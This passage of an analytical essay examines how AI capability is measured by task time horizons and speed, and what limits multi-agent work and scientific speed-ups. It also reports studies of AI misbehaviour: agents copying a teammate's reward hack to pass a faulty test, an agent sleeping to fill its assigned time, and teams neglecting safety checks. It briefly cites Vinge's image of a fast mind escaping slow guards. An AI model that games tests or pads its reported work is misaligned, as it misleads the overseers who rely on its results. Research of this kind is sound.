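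This is a natural standard for a definition that compares AI with people, but METR's data are poorly suited to it. Kwa says the human testers often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. Counting those failures makes people look less reliable than they are, so AI appears to overtake them too soon. The result also depends on where two fairly flat curves cross, and a small change in either curve can move the crossing point a long way.

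### Software and other fields

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those in visual computer use were far shorter. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

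If horizons in both fields doubled every 3.6 months, the 40- to 100-fold gap would put visual computer use 19 to 24 months behind software. The weaker fields would eventually reach the same horizons, but a system that had to meet a "weeks" condition in every field would do so about two years after it met the condition in software.

Nathan Witkin, who wrote the Transformer article, doubts that the similar trends are independent evidence. In a reply published by Transformer, he argues that the benchmarks in METR's comparison share the same faults: many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. If that training explains part of the improvement, scores on several benchmarks could rise together without a similar improvement in ordinary work.

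In some fields, the time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between the two in video understanding. Kwa did not know why OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate on freelance programming jobs and the price of those jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take.

*OSWorld 2.0* shows that the time a task takes a person is informative but not enough to describe the work an AI can do. Its 108 tasks in ordinary computer programs take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a written guide, reading untidy receipts, finding order records in email and bank accounts, and responding to a message that changes the task halfway through. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 83.5% on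 a version of the older OSWorld benchmark, where the median task takes a person about two minutes.

Fitting METR's curve to those two results gives a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a horizon about 40 times as long on software tasks. The calculation is very rough because it treats every task in each benchmark as having the median length and ignores other differences between the benchmarks.

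A 17-minute horizon would still be a bad way to choose work for the agent, because it struggled with many tasks that people finished quickly. Agents could usually carry out individual actions, but they failed because they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. A short task with several easily forgotten conditions may therefore be harder for an agent than a long one with a single clear goal.

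The result also depends on what counts as success. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available marks, more than twice its rate of complete success. A partly completed expense claim may be useful to an employer who can finish it, but it counts as a failure when calculating a time horizon.

Even within software, a few tasks can greatly change a model's horizon. Barry found that removing the public tasks, about 15% of METR's total, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon falls mainly because it scored high on a handful of public tasks that involve making a program or an AI model perform better, which it is especially good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks.

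### Work that is hard to check

A computer program can score METR's standard tasks, but much paid work can't be scored this way. Code can pass every test and still be badly organised or hard for a colleague to maintain. METR reports that agents did worse on "messier" tasks in its original study, and that their performance dropped substantially in later work when results were judged as a whole instead of scored automatically.

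Training may widen this gap. Any task that a computer can score can also be used to train a model by rewarding it when it succeeds. Kwa points out that AI companies train their models this way extensively, so a benchmark of automatically scored tasks will tend to overstate performance on real work. To avoid this, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which Kwa says is hard.

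The rate of progress may also differ between kinds of task. Epoch AI, a research group, found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A doubling time of 3.6 months on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of the same pace in, say, choosing a research question.

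In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues expanded METR's tests to include tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of these tasks.

METR researchers scored AI models' designs for new tests of AI systems. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. The models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A design can apparently clear METR's bar even if its staff would not want to use it.

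In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) included a similar exercise, a collection of rated conceptual arguments, in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Because no program decides whether an argument is good, the standard has to come from human ratings. People may reasonably disagree about those ratings, so a gap between a model's ratings and a person's is harder to interpret than a failed software test.

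Results like these would be difficult to express as a time horizon. METR could record how long a person takes to design a good evaluation, but the success rate would depend on how demanding the reviewers were. Opus 5.5 might have a respectable horizon if they approved anything "borderline above the bar", but it would have none if they approved only designs they would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

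In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no other public model METR had evaluated could. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with the tasks it had, but judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

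## How fast AI works compared with people

A time horizon doesn't measure how fast an AI works. METR could give two agents the same horizon even if one took ten minutes on a task that takes a person 27 hours and the other took ten hours. Measuring speed requires timing the AI as well as the person.

### Reading and writing

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a person who types 40 words a minute produces just under 0.9 tokens a second. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed is therefore about 9 to 89 tokens a second for writing.

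Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, showed most of the leading ones generating 50 to 110 tokens a second in early November 2026, roughly 55 to 125 times the typist's speed. Even the slowest model with a measured speed, Command A, was 19 times as fast as the typist.

Models read even faster than they write. vLLM, a project that develops software for running models, reported that one installation of Qwen 3.5 397B began responding less than a second after receiving a 10,000-token prompt. A person reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour to read the same text, so the model read it more than 1,800 times as fast.

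The user may still wait a long time for an answer, because most leading models first write out their reasoning, which the user often cannot see. Many models let the user choose how much effort goes into this reasoning. The table uses Artificial Analysis' November figures for a 500-token answer (about 375 words), which the typist would take 9 minutes 23 seconds to type. The last column shows Artificial Analysis' overall score for each model's ability.

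| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Writing speed compared with typing | Time to a finished answer | Answer speed compared with typing | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 94 | 106× | 633 s | 0.9× | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 78 | 88× | 17 s | 32× | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 67 | 75× | 356 s | 1.6× | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 50 | 56× | 13 s | 45× | 43 |
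| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 89 | 100× | 158 s | 3.6× | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 99 | 111× | 23 s | 25× | 54 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 1,779× | 0.9 s | 625× | – |

At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 took slightly longer than the typist. Its answer began after 627 seconds, enough time to generate about 44,000 words of reasoning at 94 tokens a second. The typist would need 18 hours to type that much.

The comparison favors the typist, who already knows what to write. Someone who had to think for an hour first would take 69 minutes, and Opus 5.5 would be more than six times as fast.

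The waits also depend on how Artificial Analysis measures them. By 23 November, it listed a wait of 337 seconds for Opus 5.5, and the waits for several other models had also fallen by roughly half. A change of method is the likelier cause, since so many models are unlikely to have sped up at once. Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model by then, took 198 seconds to start answering at maximum effort, making it a little under three times as fast as the typist.

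Amodei's range therefore holds for how fast leading models generate text and for finished answers at low effort. It holds for finished answers at maximum effort only if the comparison includes the person's thinking time.

### Model size, chips and price

To generate a token, a chip has to read from memory all the parameters (the numbers that make up a model) used for that token. Larger models tend to be slower because the chip has more to read. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, Artificial Analysis measured 39 tokens a second for one that uses 95 billion parameters per token, 59 for one that uses 17 billion, and 128 for one that uses 10 billion. But a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters ran at 43, so speed also depends on factors other than size.

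Speed also depends on the chips and the software that runs the model. vLLM reported running the open model DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens a second, more than four times the speed that most companies hosting it achieve.

Speed also costs money. A company can process many users' requests together on the same chips, which makes each request cheaper but slower. In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast, at six times the standard price, according to Willison. For the agent that spent 10 minutes writing code and 30 minutes running tests, fast mode would cut the writing to 4 minutes and the whole run from 40 minutes to 34. The team would pay six times as much for the text the agent writes, and task speed would rise from 12 to 14.

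The leading models of November 2026 write about 1.5 to 3 times as fast as the 2024 systems in Amodei's footnote, which produced about 33 tokens a second. They may also write more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 needed over 36 minutes per task at maximum effort, about 50% longer than Opus 4.8.

### Agents and people doing the same work

METR says that agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully", mostly because they take fewer actions. Published comparisons range more widely, from about 8.5 times human speed in the 2025 comparison of human and AI workers to about 0.45 times human speed for Sonnet 4.6 on the web tasks of *ClawBench*.

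The computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, fall between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives roughly 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so their task speeds would be about 2.4 and 1.3. These figures are rough because OpenAI simulated the delays and its times seem to include tasks that the agents failed.

OpenAI also advertises that Astra can do many time-consuming everyday tasks "faster than you can". It reports that Astra, with an improved harness, completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol, so the claim is plausible for some tasks. But the same speedup would still leave Sonnet 4.6 slower than people on *ClawBench*, at 312 seconds per task compared with 266.

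Two agents can also take very different times to produce similar work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt computer programs using only the finished program and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 85 minutes and passed 65% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and passed 61%. Relative to a person doing the same tasks, GPT-5.5's speed would be nearly five times that of Claude Opus 4.8.

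The models' estimates are close to METR's "several times". When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to forecast how long a task would take, Claude Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Nobody timed professionals to check these guesses.

Another way to compare speed is to give people and agents the same amount of time and compare their scores. METR's RE-Bench did this in 2024 with seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but their scores improved less with extra time.

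These results mean that task speed depends on how good the work has to be. The 2024 agents reached a modest score much sooner than the experts, but they might never have reached the experts' best scores. A single figure such as "ten times faster" would be misleading for both levels of quality.

Later agents still often gain little from extra time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three of them, Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra, to work on the same tasks for different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Each agent scored the same with the shortest and longest periods on 62 to 64% of tasks, and scored higher with the longest on only 23 to 25%. Some tasks left no room for improvement, such as multiple-choice questions the agent had already answered correctly. But extra time sometimes made a large difference. Fable 5.1, for example, scored 36% on a computer task when asked to work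 for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. No people took part, so the study does not show whether experts would still benefit more from extra time.

### Why whole jobs speed up less

A model that writes faster does not make the team's tests run any faster. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl developed for machines with several processors, gives the effect on the whole job:

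overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a job takes a person 100 minutes, with 80 spent thinking and writing and 20 spent waiting for software. An AI that thinks and writes 50 times as fast would need 1.6 minutes for the thinking and writing but would still wait 20 minutes, so it would finish the job in 21.6 minutes, 4.6 times as fast as the person. If thinking and writing took 95 of the 100 minutes, the AI would finish in 6.9 minutes, 14.5 times as fast.

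Making the AI even faster would add little. At 100 times human speed, the two speed-ups would be 4.8 and 16.8, and an AI that did its part instantly would reach only 5 and 20. An AI that is 50 times as fast as a human would match the superhuman coder's thirtyfold speed only if no more than about 1.4% of the original time stayed unchanged, or about 8 minutes of a 10-hour job.

Some work consists mostly of waiting, such as for cells to grow or people to answer, and a faster AI shortens it only slightly. Amodei points out that cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, that growing cells for an experiment can take days or weeks, and that scientists often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. If a study needs 20 hours of human work and five days for cells to grow, an AI that does the work 50 times as fast shortens the study from 140 hours to about 120, a speed-up of 1.16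 times.

The law assumes the slow part stays the same, but an AI may do the job differently. An agent that looks up fewer things spends less time waiting for web pages. Amodei expects AI to get around some of the larger delays eventually, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. An agent can also add delays by running the same tests repeatedly.

Checking and failed attempts reduce the speed-up further. In the next table, the AI does its part of the job 50 times as fast as a person would, and checking each attempt takes 5% of the time the job takes without AI. After a failure, the agent starts again and repeats the waiting, except in the last row, where a person does the job by hand instead.

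| Circumstances | Speed-up if AI speeds up 80% of the job | Speed-up if AI speeds up 95% of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds, nobody checks | 4.6 | 14.5 |
| Every attempt succeeds, a person checks | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| 80% of attempts succeed, a person checks | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 50% of attempts succeed, a person checks | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 50% succeed, a person checks and redoes the failures | 1.3 | 1.6 |

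For an agent like this, reliability matters more than speed. If it speeds up 95% of the job and half its attempts succeed, doubling the speed of its part raises the overall speed-up from 4.2 to 4.6. Raising its success rate to 80% instead would raise the overall speed-up to 6.7.

### Running for 24 or 30 hours

In 2025, developers began to advertise how long their agents could keep working. Anthropic said in September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. In November OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

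METR's 50% time horizons for the same models were far shorter. Sonnet 4.5's was 2 to 2.7 hours, depending on the testing software, and METR's first estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2.7 hours. These figures are compatible with the companies' because the companies reported how long the models ran, while METR reported how long the tasks take people.

If Sonnet 4.5 worked five times as fast as a person, 30 productive hours would amount to 150 hours of human work. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, it would complete only about 3% of tasks that long, so a successful 30-hour run would have been unusual. The companies described runs they had observed without saying how often such runs happened or succeeded, and they may have chosen jobs that suited the agent.

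A long run can also consist of easy decisions. Wang and colleagues give the example of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business where runs exceed 20 million tokens. Every model tested on it had some runs go wrong, through forgotten orders, misread delivery schedules or repeated loops.

### Whether agents can work for a set time

By October 2026, a user could get some agents to run for a long time just by asking. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and told them to work on each for a "full" period of between one minute and 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, with a different period each time.

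| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Sol | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Astra | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. On one programming contest problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150.

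Fable 5.1 also tended to think before checking the time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time so it could keep to the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes. That run used OpenAI's harness, Codex, but Fable 5.1 also missed most of the requested times in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the difference between it and Astra comes mainly from the models.

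Astra finished on time, but it did not always spend all of that time working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs in which Astra used tools and finished on time. In 11 it was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may be useful, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. The sample is small and comes mostly from three benchmarks, so the proportions could differ for other work.

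Astra works for about as long as it is told to, so its running time is a poor measure of both ability and speed. When asked to spend 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes on the same science question, it took 1.4, 5.2 and 20.3 minutes. Its task speed on the longest run was therefore about a fifteenth of that on the shortest. A fair measurement of task speed has to let the agent stop when it has finished.

When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not set a time, the median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three. These agents tended to overestimate how long their work would take, whereas people usually underestimate it. Sol's forecasts were typically about three times too high.

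The agents could tell fairly accurately how long a finished run had taken, but only by reading the times in its record. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to a factor of more than five. A language model has no internal clock, so an agent needs a clock tool to keep to a schedule. Fable 5.1 had access to a clock in every run but still missed the requested time by more than 5% in 96% of them.

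## What a system that met the definitions could do

People usually cite task length and speed as evidence for a larger claim. Four inferences are common:

1. An AI completes long tasks, so it can plan, remember and recover from mistakes.
2. An AI completes tasks of moderate length, so it can do almost anything, because long projects split into shorter tasks.
3. An AI runs as a million copies at ten times human speed, so it does the work of ten million people.
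4. An AI thinks much faster than people, so it is more intelligent than they are.

Each inference also needs a premise about how the AI works or what the work is like, and that premise is often false.

### From long tasks to planning and memory

A person who spends weeks on a project has to plan it, remember earlier decisions and recover from mistakes. An AI could complete the same project without those abilities if it worked differently from a person. According to METR, agents often write code in one go where people would develop it step by step. An agent trained on thousands of similar programs may never make the mistakes that an engineer would have to recover from.

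The C compiler that agents wrote in early 2026 is a larger example. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system.

The agents worked in nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with no memory of the others. They read progress notes from earlier sessions to work out where the project stood, and usually picked the next most obvious problem. No agent managed the project as a whole. Carlini put most of his effort into designing tests and feedback, and added stricter checks when new features began to break old ones.

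The model therefore relied on the notes for much of its memory and on the tests to catch many of its mistakes. The compiler is good evidence of what the model can do with notes and tests, but weaker evidence of how it would handle work that has no reliable tests, such as reorganising a hospital department.

Failure on long tasks is just as hard to interpret. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post on LessWrong, notes that many of METR's long tasks involve cryptography or machine learning, so a model might fail them because it lacks specialised know-how. The post describes this as unlikely for METR's tasks but says it could explain many failures on large projects in general. Another possible explanation is that errors build up over many steps, as in Ord's half-life model.

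A direct test of planning and memory would change the requirements halfway through a task or take away the system's notes. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* changed the requirements this way, and agents often forgot instructions or missed the new information.

### From moderate tasks to almost everything

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo's highest level is AI that can do year-long tasks, because even much longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, nearly always split into parts that can be done without understanding the whole.

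This argument assumes that the AI can work out how to split the task. Once a proof is finished, a mathematician can list its steps and estimate how long each would take. Before that, nobody knows which steps the proof will need, and working that out may take longer than any single step.

Carlini's agents had this problem on a small scale. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the core of Linux was a single large job, and 16 agents were no more useful than one because they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

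Carlini divided the work among the agents by using an existing compiler, GCC. A program randomly picked most of the files for GCC to compile, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the result failed, the bug was in the new compiler's share, so different agents could look for different bugs in different files. Before this, the agents could fix the bugs but had no way to divide them up. The method relied on a finished compiler for comparison, and the makers of a new kind of product would have no equivalent.

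A commenter on Ngo's post gave another possible exception, learning a profession such as surgery. The training divides into lessons, but one learner has to take them all because later lessons build on earlier ones. Ngo's framework partly covers this, since "becoming proficient in new fields" is on its list of one-month tasks.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a striking test of whether agents can complete a very long project. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking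 it by computer took another 17 hours.

Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. This is a maximum, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. The figure also measures the agents' running time, so it does not give the length of the task. Nobody knows how long a team of people would have needed.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens a second and one message every 20 minutes. They wrote roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they did most of their work between messages. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. This fits OpenAI's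 own figure of "millions of dollars", reported in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The result supports Ngo's view in one respect. Agents that ran for less than four days solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so somebody or something had divided it into manageable parts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as "autonomous" but also as under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who made several choices that shaped the search:

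- They gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
- They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved one version of it in about 50 hours.
- They then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
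- They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them. The group that found the proof had received this help.

Scientific American reports that the agents also built on an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using the same approach, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted it after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

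The proof is strong evidence that agents can solve extremely long problems when a computer can check the answer and people provide some direction. With such a check, agents can fail thousands of times and use only computing power. By contrast, a company cannot try 10,000 strategies on its customers and keep the one that works. The agents also never had to wait for a laboratory result or, apart from occasional new instructions, another person's decision.

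The proof does not give a success rate either. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, then focused on the one that looked most promising. Its announcement reports no solutions to the other Millennium problems.

### From copies to a workforce

A million copies of a system working at ten times human speed seem equivalent to ten million people working around the clock, or to 42 million working 40 of the week's 168 hours. This may be a fair estimate for a million unrelated jobs, such as answering separate customers' questions, but it fits a single project less well because some steps have to wait for others.

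Suppose a project takes 10,000 hours of human work, and the longest sequence of steps that must be done in order takes 500 hours. The project will take at least 500 hours however many people join, and no more than 20 of them can be busy on average. A million AI copies working at ten times human speed could finish in 50 hours, but only 20 of them would be busy on average.

Dividing work in which each step limits the next can make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning game in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70%. However, each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so these results measure the effect of dividing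 a fixed amount of computing, whereas a million copies of a system would also bring more computing power.

Another disadvantage of copies of one model is that they tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports on groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests. Groups running OpenAI's Sol completed 6 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

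In larger groups, many agents may do nothing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had each agent run jobs for a different researcher, using a shared computing budget. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for Sol. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent handling all the requests achieved 64%.

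Those agents served people with competing requests, and copies with a shared goal might cooperate better. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent.

But a shared goal does not guarantee that anyone looks after the whole project. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents, one project manager and eight programmers all running the same model, build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Claude Mythos Preview, and about 1 point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

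Agents in teams tended to keep to their own parts and were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. Missing more cases also made treatment cheaper, so the gap reflects both poorer checking and a different balance between catching cases and lowering costs. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving everyone a written safety specification reliably closed the gap, but group chats and reviews did not.

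Cheating can also spread through a team of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When the team's shared record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The danger depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But if a developer ran a million copies of a susceptible model, all of them would share the weakness.

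Organising the work also takes more effort as the number of agents grows. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept rising. These figures measure token use, not speed or quality. A coordinator can greatly reduce the number of links between agents, but no coordinator can read a million reports, so a very large team would need layers of managers.

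Most of these experiments used a few dozen agents at most, while the Navier–Stokes group shows that thousands can work together usefully on a suitable problem. The experiments are a reason to expect much less than ten million workers' output on most projects, especially badly organised ones, but they do not set a fixed limit on team size.

Computing power limits how many agents can run at once and how fast they can work. A million agents writing as fast as the Navier–Stokes group would produce 41 million tokens a second, about the full capacity of the training computers in the example from the Anthropic talk described earlier. At ten times that speed, the same computers could run only about 100,000 agents. A million agents working at the original speed for 88 hours would cost about $650 million at Astra's public price.

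### From speed to superior intellect

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined enormously speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight. He called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and something more profoundly different "strong superhumanity".

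Even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. Vinge describes a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. Each second of the guards' time would give the prisoner more than 11 days to plan an escape.

Vinge also mentions the opposite possibility, a mind equal to a human's that runs on weak hardware and is "literally slow". A brilliant physicist's mind running at a hundredth of normal speed would take nearly two years to do a week's work, but the work might be better than anyone else's. This mind would fail Amodei's speed condition, while Ngo's t-AGI has no such condition. The table adds the fast accountant from the earlier example and a mathematician with no lasting memory.

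| Imagined mind | Faster than people? | Completes tasks that take people a week? | Has ideas that most experts could not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog's, at 1,000 times normal speed | Yes | No | No |
| A competent accountant's, at 1,000 times normal speed | Yes | Yes | No |
| A brilliant physicist's, at a hundredth of normal speed | No | Yes | Yes |
| A brilliant mathematician's, at normal speed, losing all new memories every hour | No | No | Yes |

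Speed can make up for a lack of insight when answers are easy to check. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If the chance is zero, as it presumably is for a dog's mind at any speed, more attempts do not help. Without a reliable check, a fast mind may produce the right answer and fail to recognise it.

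The Navier–Stokes result does not separate the effect of running many copies from the effect of using a more capable model. OpenAI used a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and replaced it with a further trained version during the search. It did not report whether 10,000 copies of Astra could have found the proof, or whether fewer copies of the stronger model would have been enough.

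### What would hold back a fast, intelligent system

Suppose a system really is fast, numerous and brilliant. How much it speeds up science then depends on what else science needs. Amodei borrows an idea from economics, that adding more of one input helps little when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and lists five things that could limit them:

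- **The speed of the outside world.** Hardware and people take time to respond, just as cells and animals do.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much until someone builds a bigger accelerator.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every hour, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about ten hours.
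- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow the use of new technology. Amodei's examples include clinical trials, nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing requires a minimum amount of energy.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models this idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including AI. Progress depends on an average of the results that gives the most weight to the weakest ones. Jones mostly uses the harmonic mean, the type of average behind Amdahl's law, because an earlier study of hundreds of fields found that it roughly fit the typical field.

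Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Those tasks then take no time, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. They also cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend that third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. Progress is therefore 2.25 times as fast. If only half of the machine tasks improve, because the others need microscopes and buildings, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

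The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table uses Jones's formula and assumes that machines initially do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Progress if machines become 10 times as productive | Progress if machines become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7× | 2.25× |
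| 25% | 2.5× | 4× |
| 50% | 4.1× | 9× |
| 80% | 9.6× | 56× |
| 90% | 14× | 225× |

An AI that automates 80% of human tasks and makes machines ten times as productive does more for research than one that automates half of them and makes machines infinitely productive. Jones concludes that even Amodei's powerful AI would not make progress ten times as fast in a field where more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

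The economy as a whole has a second set of bottlenecks, because easy progress in one industry does little for the others. But a modest gain would still matter. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would bring living standards to about 50 times their starting level after 150 years.

Amodei accepts that bottlenecks would matter a lot at first, but argues that AI would gradually overcome them. It might replace some animal experiments, build better instruments, or help improve the clinical trial system. In Jones's model, each of these would let AI take over more tasks or make the remaining ones cheaper, so progress would move down the table.

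Amodei's main evidence comes from biology. About one major discovery a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR, may drive more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for general gene editing.

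This is a good argument that some discoveries were delayed by a lack of ideas rather than a lack of experiments. It is less convincing for discoveries delayed by a lack of money or support, which Amodei also mentions. Early work on mRNA vaccines struggled for years because few people backed it, and an AI with an equally unpopular idea would still need somebody to provide a laboratory.

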